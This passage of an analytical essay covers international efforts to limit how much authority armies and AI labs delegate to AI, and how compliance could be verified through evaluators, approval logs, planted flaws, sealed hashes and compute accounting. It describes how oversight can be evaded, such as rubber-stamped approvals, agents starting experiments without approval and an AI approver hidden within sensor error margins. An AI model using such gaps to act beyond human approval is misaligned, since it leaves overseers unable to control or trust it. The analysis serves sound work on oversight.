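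The report still calls for "control and human judgment", but governments can interpret this loosely. Turkey put on record that the phrase does not require constant, direct human control in every phase of an attack and adds nothing to existing law. On that reading, a commander who approved a search area and a list of target types in the morning might have exercised enough judgment over a strike that evening. Human Rights Watch regretted in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the report did not reflect all the progress made in the talks, but still considered it a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

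### The case against a binding treaty

At a preparatory meeting the following week, governments explained what they wanted next. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of the meeting, records Russia's position most fully. Russia considers existing international humanitarian law, which protects people in war, fully applicable to AI weapons. It sees no convincing reason for further restrictions and thinks each state should decide how people control its weapons. It also argues that autonomous weapons can reduce harm in war.

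That last argument has some merit, because a weapon that hits its target more often may kill fewer bystanders. But it is also a reason to require that autonomous weapons be reliable, and Russia helped to delete that requirement. Existing humanitarian law forbids attacks that do not distinguish soldiers from civilians, but it does not specify whether a person must approve each strike, so a government that relies on it alone can delegate as much as it believes is lawful.

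The United States didn't reject a new mandate, but it wanted several years, more meetings and expert subgroups to work out how existing law applies, along with voluntary exchanges about what each country does. India also preferred more discussion and warned against stigmatising new technology. It added that states face different security threats, which is close to saying that limits would put some states at a greater competitive disadvantage than others.

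Austria answered that another round of discussion would not settle questions still open after ten years. Panama suggested cutting the talks to five days at most if they would only repeat earlier ones.

### The review conference of November 2026

All 128 members met for a review conference in the week of November 16. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted to negotiate a binding treaty within a year. By the middle of the week, 98 states supported a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the main proposal shrank over the following days.

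| When | Proposed task |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Saturday, about 2:00 a.m. | Negotiate "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 a.m. | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Russia objected to the word "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". Its chief delegate reportedly said that Moscow had not instructed him to accept negotiations of any kind. Løvold, who writes for a newsletter published by the advocacy group Lex International, also blames the United States, but attributes the objections in the final hours only to Russia.

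Governments have therefore replaced the mandate that expired in 2026 with a new one, but have not agreed on a treaty. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that they will try to work out a possible accord by 2028 but have not committed to binding rules. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" but admitted that one could see the glass as half empty. In the meantime, the new mandate does not change how much authority any army delegates to AI.

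The convention's voting rule makes failure likely even when nearly everyone agrees. If each of 128 members had an independent 99% chance of accepting a text, all would accept it only 28% of the time. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026) cites a Guardian report that the convention has produced no new law regulating weapons in 30 years. In 1995, its members did ban one weapon in advance, lasers designed to blind people permanently. No army depended on such lasers, so members lost little by giving them up.

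### Negotiating without the objectors

Løvold concludes that states serious about a treaty will have to pursue it elsewhere. They could use the General Assembly or a conference of willing governments, where no single state has a veto. Russia, India, South Africa and South Korea all oppose moving or splitting the talks. South Korea argues that rules made without the major powers would be less effective. A government that opposes any treaty has an obvious reason to prefer a forum where it can block one.

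The treaty banning anti-personnel landmines shows that countries may abandon a limit their rival never accepted. Willing governments negotiated it outside the UN convention in 1997, and more than 160 countries joined, but the United States, Russia and China did not. After Russia invaded Ukraine, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave. They had accepted the military disadvantage while an invasion seemed unlikely, then judged it too great. Still, the treaty led many countries to destroy their mines, so a rule can achieve something even if the countries with the largest armies don't join, though it is least reliable for the countries that border one of them.

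### The Chinese and American positions

China has said less than Russia or the United States about what it would accept. At the preparatory meeting it welcomed the experts' report, supported the "continuous development of rules" and asked for a mandate that everyone could accept. It did not say whether the rules should be binding. Its 2018 working paper uses a definition so narrow that China could support a ban that covered almost none of its own weapons.

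Chinese official language on advanced AI in general has become more urgent. In November 2026 an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

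An essay warning of a danger does not bind the Chinese government, and a country that is behind in a race gains if its rival slows down first. But Chinese AI could create the same danger. If Chinese leaders believe the warning, they would gain less from racing alone than they would in a prisoner's dilemma, which makes an assurance game more plausible. American officials could test this by proposing a small limit on both countries and seeing whether China accepts checks on compliance.

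American policy is divided along similar lines. The White House Accord treats superintelligence as something companies must keep under control, while the military's strategy treats moving too slowly as a greater risk than imperfect alignment. InternetUA reports that in June 2026 President Trump ordered an update of the Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons within 90 days. The Pentagon had not published a new version by late September, so Chinese negotiators had to discuss limits on American weapons without knowing what America's rules would soon allow.

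### Three possible treaties

A treaty is easier to reach if each state loses little by withdrawing authority from AI and few states have to join. It also helps if each state would suffer from its own AI's failure, because the state then has a reason to comply even when nobody is watching. The table compares three treaty subjects by these standards.

| Subject | Penalty for withdrawing alone | States needed at first | Who suffers if the AI fails |
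|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear launch | Close to zero if the country's weapons can survive an attack | Two or three, and eventually all nine with nuclear weapons | Both sides |
| Weapons that select people as targets | Moderate, but high where jamming cuts off the operator | Dozens, including neighbours at war | Mostly enemy soldiers and civilians |
| Automated AI research | High, and probably rising | Two, the United States and China | Possibly everyone |

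Limits on autonomous weapons that target people have the most public support, but the major powers are least likely to accept them. Drones are cheap enough for many armies to build, and an army may lose battles if it observes the limits while its enemy does not. The International Committee of the Red Cross has recommended since 2021 that states ban autonomous weapons that target people. Such a ban would still let a battery fire automatically at missiles and let drones steer themselves to targets that people had chosen, so the military disadvantage of complying would be moderate. But a government that deploys the banned weapons suffers little of the harm from their mistakes, so it has a stronger incentive to cheat than it would with weapons that endangered its own people.

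An agreement on AI research needs fewer countries, because American and Chinese companies build nearly all of the most capable models. If both countries required people to approve major research decisions, neither would fall behind the other by complying. But both would be strongly tempted to cheat. Suppose research with full delegation is twice as fast as research with human approval. A country that secretly broke the agreement for six months would make a year's progress and come out six months ahead. To accept such a treaty, each government would need to be confident that it could detect cheating by the other within weeks.

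A treaty on nuclear launch looks like the easiest of the three to reach. A country that secretly automated its launches would gain only minutes and could be destroyed because of a false alarm. Few states need to take part, and the United States and China have already agreed on the principle of human control.

Two recent events give reason to doubt even this. The last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals expired in February 2026. The UN General Assembly adopted a resolution in 2025 on the risks of AI in nuclear command, but the United States and Russia voted against it. They may object less to human control than to letting states without nuclear weapons write the rules. If so, a text negotiated among the nuclear powers would have a better chance.

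A treaty that only repeated the Lima statement on human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons would not return any authority to people, since no government admits to having delegated that decision. The United States could ask China and Russia to accept the wording it shares with Britain and France, and to agree on what "informing" a decision means. For example, the three countries could agree that officers must confirm an attack from two independent sources before telling a leader about it, and that AI may not filter out evidence of a false alarm. Any country whose AI already sorts its warnings might then have to take back some authority from it. This would add a delay of a few minutes, which is minor for a country with submarines at sea but could be too long for one whose missiles would be destroyed before it could launch them.

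## Verifying withdrawal and responding to a breach

In January 1994, Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin agreed that their countries would stop aiming long-range nuclear missiles at each other. The missiles stayed in place, and either country could have restored the old targets within minutes. Neither could check whether the other had kept its word. Withdrawing authority from AI raises the same problem, because an inspector has to find out whether a person or an AI makes a decision, and that may depend on a software setting.

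Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, warn that a drone that waits for a pilot's approval may need only a software switch to attack on its own. Reading the software would not settle the matter because, as Altmann (2024) points out in *Verification Is Possible*, an army could upload a different version as soon as the inspectors left. However, Gubrud and Altmann expect that armies would have to test powerful autonomous weapons on a large scale, which would be hard to hide.

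Many arms agreements have no verification. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) at Uppsala University reviewed 128 arms control treaties from 1817 to 2021 and found no oversight for 40% of the weapons they regulate. For instance, states regularly respect the ban on blinding lasers, although it has no compliance measures. But a country might gain far more by secretly letting AI run its research than by keeping such lasers.

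### The gain from cheating

Let *k* be how many times faster work goes when AI runs it than when people make or approve the decisions. While everyone complies, each party makes one day's progress a day. Then one party secretly gives the authority back to its AI. The others take *D* days to discover the breach (the detection time) and another *R* days to re-delegate. Over that period the cheat makes *k*(*D* + *R*) days of progress and the others make *D* + *R*, so the cheat gains

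(*k* − 1)(*D* + *R*) days.

The table shows the gain if detection takes 30 days and re-delegation takes 15. The last column shows how quickly the others would have to detect the breach and re-delegate to keep the gain below 30 days.

| Speed of AI-run work (*k*) | Gain when *D* + *R* is 45 days | Longest *D* + *R* for a gain of 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 4.5 days | 300 days |
| 2 | 45 days | 30 days |
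| 3 | 90 days | 15 days |
| 10 | 405 days | 3.3 days |

At *k* = 2, a 45-day breach is equivalent to about half of a three-month lead over an American rival. At *k* = 10, it is equivalent to more than 12 months, the upper end of Amodei's estimate of the American lead over China.

The cheat's 405-day lead is measured in days of progress at the slower, human-approved pace. If the others also re-delegate and work ten times faster, they cover the 405 days in about 40. The cheat's lead in calendar time is then always shorter than *D* + *R*, though it could still do damage in the meantime, for example by breaking into its rivals' systems. Catching the cheat and making it stop is not enough, because if everyone then returns to human approval, the others need the full 405 days to catch up.

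Nobody has published a measurement of *k* for authority alone, but an estimate of Anthropic's speedup gives some idea of its size. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 than 2. With those values, a 45-day breach would gain between 14 and 90 days. A company that requires approval only for large experiments might still work at 90% of full pace, which makes *k* about 1.1, so even a breach of several months would gain little. Modest withdrawals can rely on monthly checks, but a deep withdrawal from AI that speeds up work much more would need checks that detect a breach within days.

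Rivals can also reduce the gain by shortening *R*, which was far too long for the United States when the nuclear test moratorium collapsed in 1961.

### Embedded evaluators

Amodei considers embedded evaluators the main way to make promises about pacing verifiable. He cites the precedent of banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's own staff. But when Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, Federal Reserve supervisors had 31 open findings against it. The Fed's own review concluded that they had seen many of the weaknesses but had not made the bank fix them quickly enough. Evaluators inside AI companies have so far had even less power to make companies fix what they find.

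Inspectors can at least examine how a model was developed. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Such tests also can't show who approved the experiments behind the model.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's specific safety claims. This approach suits a withdrawal well. A company that had made the sample commitment would claim that a named employee approves every large experiment, and one experiment without that approval would disprove the claim. The evaluators should not hold shares in the company or depend on it for money. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also sets these conditions.

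The first long assessment took place at Anthropic between August 12 and October 29, 2026. Bot Mutiny reports that METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, who interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives its main conclusions but discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. But a company that withdraws authority from AI on condition that its rivals do the same has to convince those developers that it has done so. Pistillo and colleagues add that a plan to verify how much computing Anthropic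 devotes to safety was dropped partway through the assessment.

The evaluators could still disagree with the company in public. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the models Anthropic had in July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but says those models may already have crossed an early warning threshold.

OpenAI signed agreements on November 16 with four outside assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. A team of six from Apollo will spend four months inside the company, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that they get less than the employee-level access Altman promised in September, when he matched Anthropic's offer. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential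 evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable.

Another term, which matters more for checking a withdrawal, bars Apollo from publishing what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. An engineer's admission that she approves everything without reading it may be the best evidence that people have not really taken the decisions back. If OpenAI refused to confirm her account and Apollo couldn't establish it independently, Apollo could publish only that OpenAI refused and how the refusal limits the conclusions.

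Neither METR's work at Anthropic nor Apollo's at OpenAI is meant to test who makes the decisions. A check limited to that question might need fewer redactions, because an evaluator could report each month whether the company had kept its rule without describing any experiments. The evaluator would also have to be present continuously. If a team works for four months and reports only at the end, a breach on the first day could go unreported for about 120 days.

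### Approval logs and rubber-stamping

Evaluators need records, such as a log of what the AI proposed, who approved or rejected it, when, and how long that person had the proposal open. If agents started 1% of the logged large experiments without approval, a random sample of 300 of them would include at least one such case about 95% of the time (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). But sampling the log can't reveal experiments that nobody recorded.

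Even a complete and accurate log can give a false impression of who makes the decisions. Suppose a company requires an employee to approve every experiment, and its agents send her 400 proposals a day. If she approves them all, the log shows 400 human approvals and no violations, and the company passes a formal check. But in an eight-hour day she can spend an average of at most 72 seconds on each proposal, and in practice the agents choose the experiments.

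The time per decision shows that she isn't reviewing the proposals carefully in this example, but she could easily hide this by leaving each one open while she answers email. The rate at which people overrule the AI is also ambiguous. If an employee never rejects anything, she may not be paying attention, or the proposals may all be good. A company could also have its agents submit a few absurd proposals for her to reject.

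Mitchell and colleagues describe two reasons why people approve too readily. They tire of repeated requests and stop reading them closely, and they are more likely to agree with an AI if they see its answer before forming their own. An evaluator can test for the second tendency by having reviewers record their own choice before seeing the AI's in a random sample of decisions. If they choose differently from the AI in 30% of those cases but overrule it in only 1% of ordinary ones, the AI is probably making most of the decisions.

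Staff may do badly on such tests early in an honest withdrawal because they are out of practice. An evaluator should give them several months to improve before concluding that a company's approvals are a sham.

### The measures proposed by Apollo's researchers

To track the handoff of authority to AI, Pistillo and colleagues propose several measures of how much authority people keep inside an AI company. These measures could also show whether a company has reversed the handoff.

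| Measure | What it could reveal | Why it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| List of decisions reserved for people | Which authority the company says it has withdrawn | The list may leave out important decisions |
| Share of planted flawed proposals that people reject | Whether approvers use their own judgement | People may be more careful if they suspect a test |
| Computing power that agents can use without approval | How much the agents could do on their own | A low limit for each agent may allow a high total for a group |
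| Cases where an agent made a reserved decision | Whether the limits work | The company may have missed some cases |
| Time from an agent's action to a person's remedy | How long an agent can act unchecked | A quiet month reveals little about an emergency |

Planting flaws in work under review is probably the best way to test for rubber-stamping, and other industries already do something similar. American airport security adds images of fake weapons to the X-rays its staff check, and medical laboratories have to analyse samples whose correct results the testers already know. Apollo has tested Anthropic's and OpenAI's automated monitors in a similar way, but no AI company has published a comparable test of its human reviewers.

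An evaluator would need to plant a fair number of flaws. With ten planted flaws and a pass mark of eight, reviewers who typically catch half of them would pass about 5% of the time, and reviewers who typically catch 85% would fail 18% of the time. A larger test would reduce both errors but take more of the reviewers' time.

Response time matters because an agent has authority in practice until somebody stops it. In one incident at OpenAI, monitoring software flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later. The company stopped the run after another two and a half hours. The response might take much longer if many agents misbehaved at once. Anthropic's staff read about 50 transcripts a week, and at that rate a backlog of 5,000 flags would take almost two years to clear, although Pistillo and colleagues accept that a company could speed up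 in an emergency.

They also warn against company-wide averages. People may take part in most of a company's research while AI makes every decision in one project. An evaluator should therefore look at each line of research separately, especially if the company chose which projects to show.

### Sealed records of military attacks

An army will not let inspectors watch its operators during a war. Gubrud and Altmann therefore propose that inspectors check human control after the event, using records that nobody can secretly change. Their method relies on a hash, a short code calculated from a file. Changing even one bit of the file produces a different code, and nobody can reconstruct the file from the code.

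For each attack, the control station would record what the operator saw, a video of the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and the identities of the operator and the commander. The army would keep this record. A device of open design, which Gubrud and Altmann call a glass box, would store the record's hash and the time, and send the hash to a second glass box on the weapon. The hash's arrival would show that the weapon was in contact with its control station, and the timing would show whether the command came before the shot.

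An international organisation would collect the codes during inspections. Months later, when the details no longer mattered to the fighting, it could ask for the original records of some attacks, at random or because something looked suspicious. Altmann's examples of suspicious behaviour are a reaction too fast for a human and a swarm that splits into more independent groups than the available operators could control.

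The hash can prove that nobody has altered the record since the attack, but not that the operator made a real choice. If software marks a target and the operator presses the button two seconds later, the record will be genuine but the approval may be worthless. Gubrud and Altmann would address this by requiring commanders to be able to tell soldiers from civilians without relying on the machine's assessment, and to hold fire if they can't. This rule would be much stricter than the one the experts adopted in Geneva.

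Jamming also complicates verification, because a drone that has lost its link cannot exchange codes with the control station at the moment of attack. An honest army would then have the same gap in its records as one whose drones choose their own targets. For weapons that destroy themselves, Altmann suggests that the drone instead send its data back before the attack. Under heavy jamming, that would prove at most that a person chose the target while the link still worked.

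Altmann thinks the extra equipment would be cheap, because armies already record most remote attacks, and that the main obstacle is political. He also admits that the ways a party might cheat still need study. Sealed records examined months later could not stop a surprise attack, but they could deter an army that expects to answer for its conduct.

AI companies could use the same method with less delay. A company could give an evaluator the hash of its approval log every evening and keep the log private. If a dispute arose in March and the company produced its January log, the evaluator could detect any change by checking it against the hashes. Rivals would learn nothing about the company's research from the hashes.

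### Computing power as a cross-check

A sealed log may still be incomplete, but large experiments need chips and electricity whether or not anyone logs them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how inspectors could account for that computing. A company or state declares what its chips have been doing. Inspectors check the declaration, for example by repeating part of the work on computers that both sides trust, and compare the total declared work with what the chips could have done. If sensors on the power supply indicate 100 units of work and the declared projects explain only 90, inspectors need an explanation for the other ten. They also have to look for undeclared data centres.

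Baker and colleagues identify six largely independent methods of verification. Three rely on equipment: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure quantities such as power. The others rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. A party that wants to cheat will look for the weakest point, so a good system needs several methods that can detect the same violation.

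These methods are designed for rules on large-scale computing, which Baker and colleagues define as thousands of advanced chips running for months. They are much less useful for finding out who makes decisions. If a company secretly replaces its human approvers with an AI, it may run the same experiments on the same chips, and the accounts will still balance. The AI approver would need so little computing that it could fall within the sensors' margin of error. If the sensors are accurate to within 2%, a company with 100,000 chips could hide 2,000 of them.

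*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) has a similar limit. It covers how to locate computing power, confirm that known chips are not running a large training job, and check that test results are authentic. A company could pass all three checks even if AI made all its decisions.

Computing records are therefore most useful when combined with logs. If a rule required people to approve every experiment that used more than 1% of research computing, inspectors could use the chips' activity to list those experiments. They could then check the logs for an approval of each one. A missing entry would indicate a breach or a serious mistake in the records. Planted flaws would test whether people were properly reviewing the experiments they approved.

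Whistleblowers could reveal a secret change of policy sooner than either. If 200 employees know that agents have started to act without approval, and each has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given month, there is an 87% chance that at least one will report it that month. If only ten people in a military unit know, the chance is below 10%. A government could lower both figures by punishing informants, so Baker and colleagues consider how to protect whistleblowers from their own state.

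Interviews and whistleblower programmes need little preparation, but Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around equipment-based methods until engineers improve them substantially. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, recommends starting with an incomplete system that inspectors have the authority to extend quickly if governments later decide they need it. He thinks that with enough preparation, the foreseeable problems would be no harder than those nuclear inspectors have managed. He was considering AI development on thousands of specialised chips, so his optimism may not extend to checking who is in charge of them.

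### The debate over taking nuclear missiles off alert

If one side catches the other in a breach, or thinks it has, it may hurry to give authority back to its own AI, and its rival may do the same for fear of being last. Nuclear strategists have argued about a similar race for decades.

Supporters of taking missiles off alert fear a launch by mistake. In November 1979, American warning computers falsely showed a massive Soviet attack because data from a training exercise had entered the live system. In January 1995, Russian radar operators detected a research rocket launched from Norway, and officers alerted Yeltsin, who had only minutes to decide whether it was an attack. In *Taking Nuclear Weapons off Hair-Trigger Alert* (1997), Bruce Blair, Harold Feiveson and Frank von Hippel proposed steps that would take hours or longer to reverse, such as removing the warheads from missiles. This would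 allow time to discover a false alarm before anyone could launch.

Opponents answer that such steps could make a real crisis more dangerous. If both sides had stored their warheads, the first to put them back could threaten to destroy the other's missiles before they were ready. Each would have a reason to start early, and its preparations would look like the beginning of an attack. The Obama administration accepted this argument in its 2010 Nuclear Posture Review, concluding that lowering alert levels could give an enemy an incentive to attack before the United States had raised them again. Opponents also doubt that anyone could verify the status of missiles on submarines at sea.

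Supporters reply that the race is worth winning only if the winner can escape retaliation. If each side keeps enough submarines hidden at sea, neither gains much by readying its land-based missiles first. They also argue that if readying the missiles is slow and visible, the other side has time to respond and leaders have time to talk. The opponents' case is therefore strongest when all of a country's weapons are vulnerable to attack.

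The same distinction applies to AI. In research, a party that re-delegates one day before its rival gains one day of progress at *k* = 2 and nine days at *k* = 10. That lead is rarely fatal to the rival, so the rival can wait for evidence. Two armies with autonomous weapons on a shared border have less time, because the first to re-delegate might win a battle before the other has done the same. An agreement between them would be safer if it let both keep automatic missile defences. Each army would then have some protection while it investigated a suspected breach, much as hidden submarines protect a country whose missiles are off alert.

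If an agreement requires everyone to dismantle the systems that let AI act alone, honest parties will need longer to respond to a breach, a drawback that is not clear from the missile debate. At *k* = 10, adding ten days to *R* adds 90 days to the cheat's gain. The parties would do better to make re-delegation quick to do openly but difficult to do in secret. For instance, re-delegation could require two keys, one held by an evaluator who must hand it over on request after notifying everyone else. A cheat could still build a separate system without the lock, but it would then have to hide that system as well.

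### Responses from inquiry to matched re-delegation

Alarms are often false. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a rival is cheating, and a monthly check raises an alarm for 80% of cheats and 5% of honest parties. When the alarm sounds, the chance that the rival is cheating is 64%. A party that re-delegated at once would wrongly end the agreement after more than a third of alarms. If a second, independent check also raises an alarm, the chance that the rival is cheating rises to 97%.

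The parties should therefore agree on an order of responses before they need one:

1. The accused party explains what happened and hands over the relevant sealed records within two days.
2. If the records do not settle the matter, it suspends the disputed work while inspectors interview staff, examine the systems and test the approvers.
3. If the inspectors confirm a breach, it returns the decisions to people, gives up what it gained and accepts more frequent checks.
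4. If it refuses, the others give their own AI the same authority that the cheat took, but no more.
5. If it still hasn't complied by a fixed date, the agreement ends.

Suspending the disputed work allows time for a proper inquiry, because rivals fall no further behind while they wait. If the accused party kept cheating during a two-week investigation, its rivals would fall 14 days further behind at *k* = 2 and 126 days at *k* = 10, and few would wait for the result. However, an innocent party would lose up to two weeks of the suspended work, which gives its rivals a reason to make false accusations. The agreement could discourage false accusations by requiring an accuser to suspend the same kind of work for the same time.

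A party might refuse to hand over records or admit inspectors. Baker and colleagues note that inspectors could treat a refusal as a sign of a violation, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation. Otherwise a party that cheats could avoid every later step by refusing access. The agreement should still let parties keep some legitimate secrets, for instance by having inspectors read a record on the owner's premises without copying it.

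The inspectors should decide only whether a breach took place. In nuclear non-proliferation, the International Atomic Energy Agency investigates and normally refers violations to governments through the UN Security Council. Companies under a common rule could leave the penalty to a regulator. The fine has to allow for undetected breaches, so a regulator that catches half of all breaches would need to charge at least twice what a cheat gains.

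The cheat can also give up its lead by pausing the affected work while the others continue. After 20 days of cheating, the pause would have to last 20 days at *k* = 2 and 180 days at *k* = 10. Many parties would refuse to pause for that long, and nobody could make a powerful state comply.

That leaves matched re-delegation, which is a credible threat in a prisoner's dilemma because carrying it out is in each party's own interest. It also limits the cheat's lead to less than *D* + *R* in calendar time. But it brings back the risks that led everyone to withdraw, so the response should be as narrow as the breach. If a company has let its agents start large experiments without approval, its rivals can do the same and still leave deployment decisions to humans. They should also announce the terms on which they would withdraw again, such as two months of successful checks, so that the cheat has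 a reason to comply again.
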